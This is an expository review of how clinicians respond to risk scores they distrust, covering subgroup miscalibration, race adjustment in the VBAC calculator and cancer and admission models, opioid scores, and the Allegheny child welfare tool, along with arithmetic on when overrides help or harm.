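# How clinicians respond to risk scores they distrust, and whether showing the inputs helps them correct for context

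## Risk scores, subgroup errors and the clinician's freedom to depart from a score

A risk score is a number or category, computed from patient data, that estimates the chance of an outcome such as a heart attack, a return to hospital or death. Some scores are short formulas a doctor can work out on a calculator, and others come from machine-learning models that use a whole electronic health record. SCORE2, for example, estimates a European patient's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years. Doctors use risk scores to decide whom to treat, whom to screen and who gets a place in a programme with limited spaces.

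In most of these settings, the score is advisory and a clinician makes the decision. The clinician may have reason to think that a score is wrong for a particular subgroup of patients who share a characteristic such as race, sex, age or housing status. The clinician also has context that the model lacks, including what a recorded input means for this particular patient. A decision that departs from what the score implies is called an override. Whether overrides help patients depends on whether clinicians override the scores that are wrong, and on what they use instead. Many developers now show how much each input raised or lowered a patient's prediction, partly in the hope that clinicians will see where the prediction needs adjusting. These contributions are often computed with Shapley values, a method for dividing a prediction among its inputs.

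### From a score to a decision

Clinicians use a threshold to turn a risk score into a decision. In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) set out the reasoning in its simplest form. They count the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, or will get it, as 1, and the drawbacks of treating anyone as c. Treating a patient whose risk is r then yields r − c on average, and doing nothing yields 0, so treatment is worthwhile when r is greater than c. At the threshold, the benefits and drawbacks cancel, so a threshold of 7.5% for statins implies that a patient at exactly 7.5% gains nothing, on balance, from taking the drug. But if a programme has room for only a few people, its capacity sets the threshold, and many patients below it would still have benefited.

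All of this assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning that predicted risk agrees with observed risk. Among patients with a score of 30%, for example, about 30 in 100 should go on to have the event. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) describes equal calibration as the same requirement applied within every group. To check it, analysts sort the patients in a subgroup into bands by score and compare the predicted risk in each band with the share of patients who had the outcome. *High dimensional predictions of suicide risk in 4.2 million US Veterans* (2024) includes plots of this comparison for veterans with low, medium and high use of health care, and the predictions match the observed rates.

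A score can be well calibrated overall and still be wrong for subgroups. If it assigns a 20% risk to two groups of equal size, but 15% of one and 25% of the other have the event, the errors cancel and the score looks perfectly calibrated overall. According to Chakradeo and colleagues, a type 2 diabetes score derived from the Framingham Offspring cohort overestimated risk for non-Hispanic White people and underestimated it for non-Hispanic Black people. A clinician is badly placed to notice such errors, because a single patient either has the event or does not, and neither outcome proves that 20% was the wrong number.

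### Four ways a score can be wrong for a subgroup

Some formulas contain a term for race or ethnicity that shifts the prediction for everyone in the group, as a calculator for vaginal birth after caesarean did until its developers revised it in 2021. Deleting the term does not guarantee calibration. Coots and colleagues took recommended models for cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and lung cancer, averaged race out of them, and compared the new predictions with the originals. Without race, the models predicted lower risks of cardiovascular disease and lung cancer for Black people, and higher risks of breast and lung cancer for Asian people. The comparison treats the original models as accurate, so it shows how far the predictions move but not which version is more accurate. A new model built without race but with other social factors might also predict better than one with race averaged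 out.

However, between 95% and 98% of people, depending on the disease, would get the same recommendation whether or not the score included race. Only people near the treatment threshold can cross it, and they stand to gain or lose little. Including race added at most 17 units of net benefit per 10,000 people in any group, where one unit is the benefit of treating one person who has the disease. The gain was larger under rationing. When statins were reserved for people with a risk above 12%, including race added about 80 units per 10,000 Black patients.

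A model can predict its target well and still mislead clinicians if the target is a poor proxy for what they care about. For example, US health systems used a commercial algorithm to select patients for care management, which offers people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the algorithm's inputs, its predictions and the later outcomes for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. The algorithm, which did not use race as an input, predicted each patient's medical costs for the next year, and the health system used that prediction as a measure of medical need.

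The score predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, so the algorithm would have passed an audit of calibration for cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But the score understated how ill Black patients were relative to White patients. At the 97th percentile, where the system automatically identified patients for enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. This happened because Black patients generated about $1,801 less in costs each year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to unequal access to care and to the way patients and the health system interact.

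To gauge the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer cut-off. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the hospital's own data, without race as an input. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top-ranked group when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions.

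Doctors had a chance to correct some of this bias. The system referred patients above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who received further information from records and insurance claims and considered whether to enrol them. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if enrolment had been random among patients with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors redressed a small part of the bias, but by their own test the difference is well within chance (P = 0.83), so the data are also compatible with no redress. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level of the score would have raised the Black share to 26.9%, which suggests that the records held useful information that enrolment did not reflect. Eligibility rules also affected who enrolled. The study did not establish whether any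 doctor suspected the score, so it leaves open how doctors would respond to one they distrusted.

Even a sound formula can produce misleading scores for a subgroup if its inputs are measured less well in that group. Chakradeo and colleagues, who wrote with practising clinicians, give the example of disease activity scores for children with inflammatory bowel disease. Families with low health literacy may under-report symptoms, which lowers the child's score and may delay diagnosis or treatment. They present this as a clinician's account of a risk and do not quantify it. Because the size of the error differs from family to family, no single adjustment for the subgroup would correct it.

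Many algorithms leave out income, education, employment and housing, though all of these affect disease. Dutch analyses cited by Chakradeo and colleagues found that SCORE2 performed worse for people of low socioeconomic status and people of non-Dutch origin, and recommended supplementing the score with clinical judgement in these groups. This recommendation allows doctors to depart from the score but doesn't specify by how much.

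### Ignoring a score and correcting it

Correcting a score means adjusting it by a reasoned amount while keeping the information it carries. Ignoring the score discards that information. To illustrate the loss, suppose that every score in a subgroup is a third too low, that the subgroup contains three strata of equal size, and that treatment is appropriate when risk exceeds 20%.

| | Low stratum | Middle stratum | High stratum |
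|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 10% | 16% | 30% |
| True risk | 15% | 24% | 45% |
| Follow the score | No treatment | No treatment (wrong) | Treatment |
| Ignore it and use the group average of 28% | Treatment (wrong) | Treatment | Treatment |
| Multiply it by 1.5 | No treatment | Treatment | Treatment |

A doctor who follows the score leaves the middle stratum untreated. One who knows the score runs low, and so uses the subgroup's true average instead, treats everyone, including patients whose risk is too low to justify treatment. Only a doctor who multiplies each score by 1.5 gets all three decisions right.

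The calculation that Coots and colleagues use for thresholds can also be used to compare the three policies. With 100 patients in each stratum, and 0.2 subtracted from the net benefit for each patient treated, following the score yields a net benefit of 25, ignoring it yields 24, and correcting it yields 29. In this example, a doctor who rightly distrusts the score, and even knows the true average risk, does slightly worse by ignoring it than by following it, because the score ranks patients correctly even though it misstates the risk in every stratum.

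Doctors can also discount a score selectively, giving it less weight for one subgroup than for others. The effect depends on what they use in its place. Suppose a doctor averages each score with the true group average of 28%. The results are 19%, 22% and 29%, which happen to lead to the right decision in all three strata, although the estimate for the high stratum is still far too low. If the doctor instead averages each score with the mean of the uncorrected scores, about 19%, the middle stratum again goes untreated. Evidence that doctors discount a score for Black patients, for example, therefore does not show that those patients get better decisions.

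Multiplying by 1.5 works here because the score is off by the same proportion everywhere. No multiplier can correct a score that ranks patients in the wrong order. The reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (2023) makes a similar distinction for developers, noting that an important difference in performance between subgroups can mean that a model's coefficients need adjusting for each subgroup, or that a subgroup needs a different model. A clinician at the bedside can do neither, and would be guessing at a correction without knowing the direction and rough size of the error.

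### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinical judgement with statistical formulas in the 1950s, described a case in which a person clearly should override a formula, however accurate it has been. The formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema this evening, but an observer learns that he has just broken his leg. The injury, which the formula does not take into account, rules out the trip.

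The broken-leg case is easy because the fact is certain, the formula leaves it out, and it almost completely determines the outcome. Some clinical context comes close to this. If a score treats missed appointments as a sign of risk, and the doctor knows that this patient missed them while in another hospital, the doctor has good reason to set that input aside. Meehl warned that people find such exceptions too often. When they make a false exception, they replace the formula's prediction with a personal judgement that may well be less accurate, and the exception feels just as justified as a true one.

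A social circumstance shared by a whole subgroup is usually a weaker reason to override a score than a one-off fact, like the broken leg that keeps a man from his usual trip to the cinema. The circumstance changes risk by a moderate amount, and the formula may already reflect part of that change through other inputs. Homelessness, for instance, may show up in a patient's record as frequent emergency visits, and a doctor who adds its full effect to a score that counts those visits has counted some of it twice. But analysts can measure an error that recurs across a subgroup and tell clinicians how large it is, which they can't do for a one-off case.

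### Trust, reliance and the four possible results

Trust is an attitude towards a tool, and reliance is how far its output changes a decision. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), a study of clinicians estimating gestational age from ultrasound images, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues note that trust guides reliance without fully determining it. A doctor may distrust a score but follow it because they have no better estimate, or trust it in general but override it for one patient. Surveys of clinicians' attitudes to a score are therefore weak evidence of how much it changes their decisions.

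The weight of advice, a common measure of reliance, is how far a clinician moves from a first estimate toward the model's estimate, as a share of the distance between the two. A doctor who first thinks 10%, sees a score of 30% and settles on 20% has a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means no movement, and 1 means full adoption. The measure is better suited to clinicians who discount a score than to those who correct it. Suppose a doctor starts at 10%, sees a score of 16%, remembers that the score underestimates risk in this subgroup and settles correctly on 24%. The weight is then about 2.3, which researchers would usually interpret as overshooting the advice.

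Sorting decisions by whether the score was right, and whether the clinician followed it, gives four results:

| | Clinician follows the score | Clinician overrides the score |
|---|---|---|
| Score is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Score is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate override, if the new decision is better |

Over-reliance includes automation bias, which is following an automated output despite available evidence that it is wrong. If a patient's score is mistakenly low but neither the record nor the patient shows any sign of trouble, a doctor who follows the score is not showing automation bias, and it is the model that needs fixing.

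In the three-strata example, every score is wrong as an estimate of risk, but only the middle stratum's score leads to a wrong decision, so overriding either of the others would do harm. Nicolson and colleagues instead judge reliance by whether the model's estimate was better than the clinician's own. By that test, a doctor who first guesses 5% for a middle-stratum patient and then moves to the score's 16% has relied on it appropriately, even though the patient's true risk is 24% and the doctor still withholds the treatment.

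## What clinicians do with a score they believe is biased

Many women who have had a caesarean can choose between scheduling another and attempting a vaginal birth after caesarean (VBAC). The standard advice was that 60% to 90% of attempts succeed. In 2007, the Maternal-Fetal Medicine Units Network, a research group supported by the US National Institutes of Health, published a calculator that estimated each woman's chance of success from her age, body mass index, obstetric history, and race or ethnicity. Black and Hispanic women scored 5 to 15 percentage points lower on average than White women with the same clinical details. *Reexamining the use of race in medical algorithms* (Kimani, 2024) gives an example in which the predicted chance of success is 48.2% with race and ethnicity included and 64.5% without them.

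A high score supports trying for a vaginal birth, so a woman whose score is wrongly low can lose the chance to have one. Critics argued that the calculator treated a social category as a biological one, and in 2021 the Network released a version without race and ethnicity.

The original scores seem to have been too low for Black and Hispanic women. *Understanding Clinician Knowledge About Race Adjustment in the Vaginal Birth After Cesarean* (Cron, Shapiro and colleagues, 2024) cites a study at an urban hospital in which the 2007 calculator underestimated these women's success rates and the 2021 version predicted success more accurately. New York City's Coalition to End Racism in Clinical Algorithms (CERCA) cites a review of 302 women's records. Of the Black and Hispanic women who had a successful VBAC, about 44% would have received an unfavourable score with race included, compared with 12.1%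 of Black women and 9.5% of Hispanic women without it. The records review is weaker evidence because this comparison leaves out the women whose attempts failed, so any calculator that raised everyone's score would do well on it.

### Working around the calculator

Rubashkin, Asiodu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Racism*, studied how clinicians used the calculator between April 2019 and October 2020, when criticism of the calculator was spreading but the Network had not yet revised it. They interviewed 12 obstetricians, 5 midwives and 31 patients from four US sites, and recorded 14 prenatal visits. The recordings show behaviour directly, but most of the evidence is what clinicians and patients said in interviews.

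Rubashkin and colleagues report that some clinicians who came to doubt the calculator began to enter every patient as White, and others stopped using it. They do not say how many did either.

Entering everyone as White is a correction, because it removes the effect of race and keeps the effects of age, weight and obstetric history. Clinicians could do this because the calculator was a public web form with a field for race, which they could change to get a new score. However, they had to assume that the estimate for a White woman was right for everyone. When the Network revised the calculator, it built a new model that replaced race with medical history, such as hypertension. If hypertension explained part of the gap between groups, entering a Black woman with hypertension as White would have made her score too high.

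A clinician who gave up the calculator could go back to quoting the range of 60% to 90%, but patients' scores in the study ranged from 12% to 95%. Some clinicians gave it up because they had noticed that the score made no difference to patients who already had a strong preference, rather than out of distrust.

Informal corrections can be uneven. Beatriz (a pseudonym), a patient with a Hispanic mother and a White father, had a score of 40% or 56% depending on which ethnicity her obstetrician entered. She recalled the obstetrician asking whether she was sure she was Hispanic, since she looked White and the answer would lower her score by "a few points". Beatriz said she was sure, and was furious that a supposedly scientific score could be so flexible. The obstetrician offered the higher score because Beatriz looked White, so a patient with the same history and darker skin would not have had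 that option.

Other clinicians overrode the score without changing it. An obstetrician counselled a Black patient with a score of 12% at length and supported her plan for a vaginal birth. When the patient arrived at the hospital, the doctor on call went along with the plan but questioned whether she had been counselled properly. The patient had the vaginal birth she wanted, though one success doesn't show that the 12% score was wrong.

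Some patients had to find out about the score before they could dispute it. A Black patient with a score of 25% recalled asking about a vaginal birth and being told immediately that she would have a caesarean. The obstetrician listed her weight, race and age only when she pressed for reasons. The UCSF Bixby Center's summary of other interviews and visit recordings by Rubashkin and colleagues describes Black and Latina women who had to reject the role of race in their scores themselves in order to pursue a vaginal birth.

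### How cutoffs carried the bias into care

The Network had found that women who attempted a vaginal birth with a score below 60% had complications at twice the rate of women with similar scores who scheduled a caesarean. Some practices set a minimum score based on this finding. One obstetrician told Rubashkin and colleagues about a policy of offering a vaginal birth only to women who scored above 63%.

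Suppose a White woman scores 70% under that policy, so her doctor can offer her the choice. A Black woman with the same age, weight and history scores 10 points lower and gets a caesarean. The rule does not mention race, and the doctor applying it may not know that race affected the score. A doctor who does know can act on that only by breaking the policy or entering a different race.

At one site with a cutoff, a quality improvement project also changed the electronic record so that clinicians had to sort each patient into a score band before completing their notes. The project aimed to identify clinicians who might be supporting vaginal births for too many low-scoring women. Clinicians could still use some judgement, but a doctor who rightly distrusted low scores for Black patients would have appeared to be ignoring the evidence.

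The case for a cutoff was weak even if the scores were accurate. Rubashkin and colleagues point out that the absolute risk of complications is small and professional guidelines advise against using a relative risk to deny women the option. A cutoff makes sense when one choice is better for nearly everyone on one side of it, but in this case two women with the same score can reasonably make different choices.

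The study has little direct evidence on how cutoffs worked in practice, because 13 of the 17 clinicians and 28 of the 31 patients came from the two Northern California sites, which had no cutoffs. Rubashkin and colleagues also cite a national survey of nurse-midwives in which 40% said that the physicians they worked with required the calculator, and another 21% said that cutoffs were used to prohibit or discourage vaginal birth. This suggests that cutoffs were fairly common, though the survey also relies on self-report.

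Rubashkin and colleagues go further and conclude that the calculator led to fewer attempts among Black and Hispanic women. That is plausible, but interviews without a comparison group cannot measure it. National birth figures don't easily settle it either. According to *Racial, Ethnic, and Geographic Differences in Vaginal Birth After Cesarean Delivery*, the share of US women with a previous caesarean who gave birth vaginally rose from 10.0% in 2011 to 14.7% in 2021, so a further rise after the revision could be a continuation of that trend.

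### Clinicians who did not know the score had changed

In 2022, Cron and colleagues surveyed obstetric staff at the eight NewYork-Presbyterian campuses that deliver babies. They invited 356 people and received 125 responses. Of the respondents, 65% said they used a validated calculator, 23% did not know that the 2021 revision had removed race and ethnicity, and 10% believed that race or ethnicity contributes to the success of a vaginal birth. People interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply, in which case awareness across the whole staff was lower.

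A clinician who distrusts the old calculator and has not heard about the revision could correct for race a second time. If she adds 10 points to a Black patient's score, as she might reasonably have done in 2019, she is now adjusting a score from which the Network has already removed race. The survey covered awareness and use, so it does not show whether anyone did this.

In the survey, clinicians who did not use a calculator also ranked 11 factors that might inform their advice. Their top choices were a previous vaginal birth, the reasons for the earlier caesarean and a previous VBAC, all of which the 2007 calculator also used. All of these clinicians ranked race and ethnicity among the bottom three. So they still used the calculator's main inputs, but combined them by judgement. We can't tell from the survey whether their estimates were any better than the calculator's.

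### Opioid scores that clinicians cannot rework

NarxCare, a commercial system that summarises a patient's prescriptions for controlled drugs, gives each patient an overdose risk score from 0 to 999. Doctors and pharmacists across the United States see the score when they decide whether to supply opioids. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* (McElfresh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found only three public studies of how well the score predicts opioid-related outcomes, all with patients from Ohio, Indiana and Michigan. The score was somewhat predictive, and about as good as simpler checklists of warning signs. At the time of the review, nobody had published an analysis of its accuracy by subgroup or an evaluation of its effect on patients.

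The formula is proprietary, so clinicians cannot change an input and see how the score changes, as they could with the VBAC calculator. Pozzi (2023), in *Automated opioid risk scores*, draws on earlier work to list some of the factors that reportedly raise a score, including how far the patient travels, how many doctors prescribe for them and how they pay. A patient may travel far because they are going from doctor to doctor for drugs, or because they live in the countryside. A doctor who knows the patient can often tell which, but can't say what the score should have been without knowing how many points the journey added.

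To protect themselves, doctors may also follow a score they distrust. Pozzi argues that doctors who prescribe opioids to a patient with a high score risk being labelled overprescribers and could lose their licences. The company's documents are inconsistent about how much freedom doctors have. McElfresh and colleagues found that its marketing materials describe the score as a way to raise awareness, while its user guides recommend specific actions for specific score ranges.

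Pozzi's article is a philosophical argument, and its main case is a journalist's account of a woman with endometriosis whose hospital and gynaecologist stopped treating her because of a high NarxCare score. Neither source measures how often doctors override these scores or for which patients. They give reasons to expect that some doctors follow scores they doubt, but data that recorded only whether doctors complied would not distinguish those doctors from ones who trusted the score.

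The Veterans Health Administration has a comparable tool, STORM, which shows the risk factors behind each patient's score and suggests ways to reduce the risk. Its developers report that it predicts less well for veterans who are older, female or not White. A doctor who learns this has reason to be cautious with those patients. But a score can predict less well because it is too high, is too low or ranks patients badly, and each problem calls for a different response.

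### A different cutoff for East Asian patients

Clinicians can correct for a biased score more easily when they know the direction of its error. The pooled cohort equations estimate a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, and US doctors have typically considered statins when the estimate reaches 7.5%. In Stanford HAI's *When Algorithmic Fairness Fixes Fail* (2020), informatics professor Nigam Shah says that the equations overestimate risk for East Asian people, and that clinicians therefore often use a different cutoff for them.

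Clinicians can correct for a biased score by changing the cutoff. Suppose the equations overestimate every East Asian patient's risk by a factor of 1.5, so a patient whose true risk is 7.5% has a score of 11.25%. Prescribing statins to these patients only above 11.25% leads to the same decisions as dividing their scores by 1.5 and keeping the usual 7.5% cutoff. But the score on the screen is still too high, so a doctor who reads it out to the patient passes on the error.

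Shah's remark is expert opinion. The article does not report which cutoff clinicians use, how many use it or whether their patients do better as a result. It describes what good selective discounting would look like, but does not show that clinicians achieve it.

### Distrust that points the wrong way

Researchers disagree about whether risk models should include race at all, so the history of the VBAC calculator isn't enough reason to distrust every score that uses race and undo its effect. As *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* describes, some object that including race judges individuals by the average of their group, while others object that leaving it out makes predictions less accurate, especially for minority patients.

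Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, found a case in which leaving race out of an algorithm did harm. They used data on 77,836 adults in the south-eastern United States, 69% of them Black, to predict who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years. One important input was family history of the disease. Black participants were less likely to report one (5.9% against 8.4% of White participants) and more likely to say they did not know, although they developed the cancer slightly more often. A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among White participants and made no detectable difference among Black participants.

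A model that ignores race has to give family history the same weight for everyone, so having no reported history lowers predicted risk equally for Black and White participants, even though for many Black participants it may only mean that the history was unknown. The race-blind model underpredicted risk for Black participants and overpredicted it for White participants. When Zink and colleagues added race and let the effect of family history differ by race, the model was better calibrated for both groups. Black participants made up 74.4% of those in the top half of predicted risk, compared with 66.1% under the race-blind model. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a similar pattern for diabetes, where a model without race and ethnicity underestimates risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimates it for White patients.

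A clinician could treat the race-adjusted cancer model as some obstetricians treated the VBAC calculator, and enter a Black patient as White. The table shows the result, calculated from the odds ratios that Zink and colleagues report. It gives the odds of cancer relative to a White patient with no reported family history, with all other inputs equal.

| | Entered as Black | Entered as White | Effect of entering the patient as White |
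|---|---|---|---|
| No reported family history | 1.38 | 1.00 | Odds fall by 27% |
| Reported family history | 1.40 | 1.80 | Odds rise by 29% |

About 94% of Black participants had no reported family history, so the workaround would lower the predicted risk of nearly all of them, and some could miss a screening test as a result. It would raise the predicted risk of the remaining 6%. A clinician who saw only that race was an input would have no reason to expect either effect.

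Including race mainly improved the model's calibration. It barely changed how well the model ranked Black participants by risk, with the area under the curve (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) rising from 0.608 to 0.611. Zink and colleagues acknowledge that differences other than poor recording of family history may have contributed, although their results held when they added income, education and insurance to the model.

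Adding race to a model can also make it miss more Black and Hispanic patients. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (Licoppe, An and colleagues, 2026) compares two neural networks that predicted which emergency patients a Boston hospital would admit. Both were trained on the same visits, one with race as an input and one without, and started from the same weights so that race would be the only real difference. Overall accuracy was 76.8% for both. But when race was added, sensitivity, the share of admitted patients that the model identified, fell from 0.535 to 0.432 among Black patients and from 0.489 to 0.389 among Hispanic patients.

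The model with race missed about 735 more of the 7,113 admissions of Black patients in the test data. It also raised about 774 fewer false alarms among the Black patients whom the hospital sent home, so accuracy hardly changed. Both changes follow from lower predicted probabilities for Black patients. Whether the lower predictions are worse depends on what the model is for. It learned from past decisions, and the hospital had admitted 28% of Black patients and 43% of White patients. If doctors had sent home Black patients who needed a bed, the model with race would have learned to do the same, and it would still look accurate when tested against those decisions. Obermeyer and colleagues found the same proxy problem with medical costs.

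A clinician would have struggled to spot race's effect on the predictions from a list of the model's most important inputs. Licoppe and colleagues used Shapley values to calculate how much each input contributed across all patients. The patient's main complaint contributed the most by far. Race contributed only modestly on average, but enough to switch the prediction for many Black and Hispanic patients between admission and discharge.

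In the cancer model, undoing the effect of race would have harmed most Black patients, while in the admissions model it would have identified more of the Black patients whom doctors admitted. To choose the right adjustment, a clinician needs to know how predicted risk compares with observed risk in the subgroup, and whether the outcome the model predicts fairly measures what patients need.

### Confidence from colleagues and from use

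Clinicians might hope to learn from experience whether a score tends to be too high or too low. Dexter, Kostick-Quenet and Blumenthal-Barby (2025), in *A multi-site study of clinician perspectives in the lifecycle*, followed clinicians at six US heart centres as they adopted the HeartMate 3 Risk Score, a new tool that estimates how long a patient with advanced heart failure would survive with and without an implanted pump. Between 2020 and 2024, the researchers conducted 76 interviews with 20 cardiologists and 14 nurse coordinators.

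Several cardiologists doubted the score at first. One thought the database behind it was too small and not detailed enough. Another noted that drug treatment had changed radically since the patients in the database were treated, and a third wanted to see repeated validation. These doubts were about using the score for all patients, not a particular subgroup. A validation study in a respected journal did not persuade them by itself. They became more willing to use the score after colleagues endorsed it at conferences. After several months of using it, most said it was accurate.

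The cardiologists could have learned little about the score's accuracy in those months, because it predicts survival at one and two years and most of the outcomes had not happened yet. They may still have been right to trust it, given the published validation. But if confidence grows through familiarity and the opinions of colleagues, it can grow just as easily when a score is wrong for a subgroup that makes up a small share of each doctor's patients. The participants were also partners in developing the tool, so other clinicians may be harder to convince. Because the evidence comes from interviews, it shows more about whether clinicians trust the score than about how much they rely on it.

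### No direct test of selective discounting

No study appears to have measured whether clinicians who distrust a score for one subgroup give it less weight for those patients. Such a study would need to record each clinician's beliefs about the score, show the clinicians patients who differ only in the characteristic that defines the subgroup, and compare how much the score changes their decisions for each group. It would also need the patients' true risks to determine whether giving the score less weight improved those decisions.

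*Data from a national survey of United States primary care physicians* describes an experiment in which 369 doctors read vignettes about either a Black or a White patient with a high genetic risk score, a low one or none. Without a score, 56.1% agreed that the patient needed a statin to prevent heart disease. The figure fell to 37.9% with a low score and rose to 89.4% with a high one. If doctors discounted the score for Black patients, the gap between the high-score and low-score figures would be narrower for those patients. However, a narrower gap would not show that distrust of the score had caused it, because the experiment did not vary what doctors believed about the score's accuracy.

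The other experiment, *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 50 US physicians advice from an AI system about a patient with chest pain and randomly assigned each physician to a video of a White man or a Black woman. The trial could test whether physicians respond differently to the same advice for different patients, but it could not separate the effects of race and sex because it changed both together. The advice concerned how to manage the patient and did not include a risk score that physicians had reason to distrust for one of the two groups.

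## Whether clinicians override the scores that are wrong

Nobody seems to have measured selective discounting directly, but several studies have examined the more basic question of whether people who are free to override a score do so more often when it is wrong than when it is right. If they do, they must be picking up some sign of which scores to distrust, though their overrides can still make decisions worse.

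### Why good aim is not enough

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations to treat or not to treat, and 100 of them are wrong. If doctors override 40% of the wrong recommendations and 20% of the right ones, they correct 40 errors but introduce 180 new ones. This happens even though they are twice as likely to override a wrong recommendation, because there are nine times as many right ones.

| Policy | Wrong recommendations followed | Right recommendations overridden | Total wrong decisions |
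|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every recommendation | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Override 40% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones | 60 | 180 | 240 |
| Override 22% of all recommendations at random | 78 | 198 | 276 |
| Override 40% of the wrong ones and 4% of the right ones | 60 | 36 | 96 |

The doctors do better than they would by overriding the same number of recommendations at random, so they have information that the tool lacks. They would still do much better by following the tool every time. To do at least as well as that, they would have to override no more than 40 of the 900 correct recommendations, or about 4.4%.

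The table gives all wrong decisions equal weight. If a useful override prevents a death and a harmful one leads to a night in hospital, 40 useful overrides may well outweigh 180 harmful ones. They break even when a useful override does 4.5 times as much good as a harmful one does harm.

The net effect of overrides also depends on how often the tool is wrong. If half of its recommendations were wrong in some subgroup, the same doctors would make 200 useful overrides and 100 harmful ones per 1,000 patients. So doctors with only a modest ability to spot errors could help patients in a badly scored subgroup and harm patients everywhere else. This is a good argument for discounting scores only in that subgroup, provided that doctors know which one it is.

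Researchers can rarely apply the test to real decisions because they usually don't know which scores were wrong. A computer fault in Pennsylvania let them do so.

### A fault in a child welfare score

In August 2016, Allegheny County began showing a risk score to the child welfare hotline staff who decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. For some time afterwards, a fault fed wrong inputs into the live score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to study how staff responded to wrong scores. The staff were call workers predicting harm to children rather than clinicians predicting illness. But they were making real decisions with serious consequences, whereas most experiments that plant wrong advice use hypothetical cases.

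The score came from two models. For each child on a call, one estimated the chance that the county would later remove the child from home, and the other estimated the chance of another call about the child. The tool converted each estimate to a score from 1 to 20, with each point covering a twentieth of the range of cases, and showed the worker the highest score across both models and all the children. If any child scored 18 or more for removal from home, the tool also flagged the call for investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the call without investigating.

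The fault made some database queries return zero when they should have returned a count or a yes, so a family's past contact with child welfare services could be left out of the calculation. The researchers later recalculated each score from the county's records and compared it with the score the worker had seen. Most of the recalculated scores were the same as the originals or close to them. Some of the larger differences arose because the records had changed since the call, for example when staff identified a different adult as the suspected perpetrator.

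In this study, a score is wrong if it differs from the one the model would have produced with the right inputs. Even a score based on the right inputs could still misjudge the child's risk. The study therefore tests whether workers resisted the effects of faulty data, which is easier than spotting that a model with accurate data is biased against a subgroup.

Workers chose not to investigate 34% of all flagged calls and 43% of the calls that the tool had flagged by mistake. The difference was larger when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the others. After visiting the investigated families in this range, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others, so the extra investigations seem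 to have been justified.

Workers were worse at overriding scores that were too high. Outside the highest score band, they investigated calls with inflated scores about as often as calls with correct scores.

Besides the score, the workers had the caller's account and could search county records on the family's demographics, criminal history and past contact with child welfare services. Those records still held the history that the faulty queries had turned into zeros. Many workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Workers who read the file carefully and barely glanced at the score would have produced much the same results as workers who noticed that the score looked wrong, so the study doesn't show which they did.

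The tool showed a score but none of its inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues think showing them could have helped or hurt. Workers might have noticed the missing history, or might have trusted the summary on the screen and stopped checking the original records.

### The later analysis of corrective overrides

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied the fault again in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a longer paper with more careful statistics. They call an override corrective if it departs from a score that the tool has miscalculated. They analysed 23,626 calls from before and after the tool was introduced, adjusting for the month, the worker and the type of allegation.

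Among calls with the same recalculated score, the odds that workers would investigate were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct. This is probably because the errors did not occur at random, since a falsely low score should itself make an investigation less likely, or make no difference if workers ignore it. Among investigated calls, the odds that the family would receive services or have an old case reopened were about 2.8 times as high when the score had been too low. These families seem to have been at higher risk than even the recalculated score indicated, and workers seem to have recognized this from other sources. This is good evidence that workers did not follow the score blindly, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a wrong score on their decisions.

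The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high for calls with a mistaken flag as for comparable calls without one, and the resulting investigations were less likely to lead to services. Only 41 calls had a mistaken flag, so the estimates are imprecise, and the difference in odds does not meet the paper's own standard for statistical significance. Fogliato and colleagues interpret the results as possible automation bias. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because workers can override wrong flags more often than right ones and still go along with some wrong flags on calls they would otherwise have closed. The approval rule gave them a reason to go along, since overriding a flag took extra effort and a supervisor's agreement.

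Mistaken flags were so rare that most of the flags workers overrode were probably correct by the recalculated score. In the arithmetic above, these would all count as harmful overrides. But the county never meant workers to decide by the score alone. The score estimates long-term risk, and a worker may have good reason to close a high-scoring call if the allegation is trivial or another worker has just investigated the family.

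### Race and income in the Allegheny results

Before they had the tool, workers investigated 68% of calls that involved a Black child and 59% of other calls. Afterwards, they investigated 62% and 53%, so the gap stayed at 9 percentage points. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that if the county had investigated only the calls with the highest displayed scores, keeping the total number of investigations the same, it would have investigated 66% of calls that involved a Black child and 51% of the others, a gap of 15 points.

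The results for income were similar. After the tool was introduced, workers investigated 58% of calls about children in poorer neighbourhoods, where at least a fifth of households were below the poverty line, and 57% of other calls. The score alone would have led to rates of 65% and 54%.

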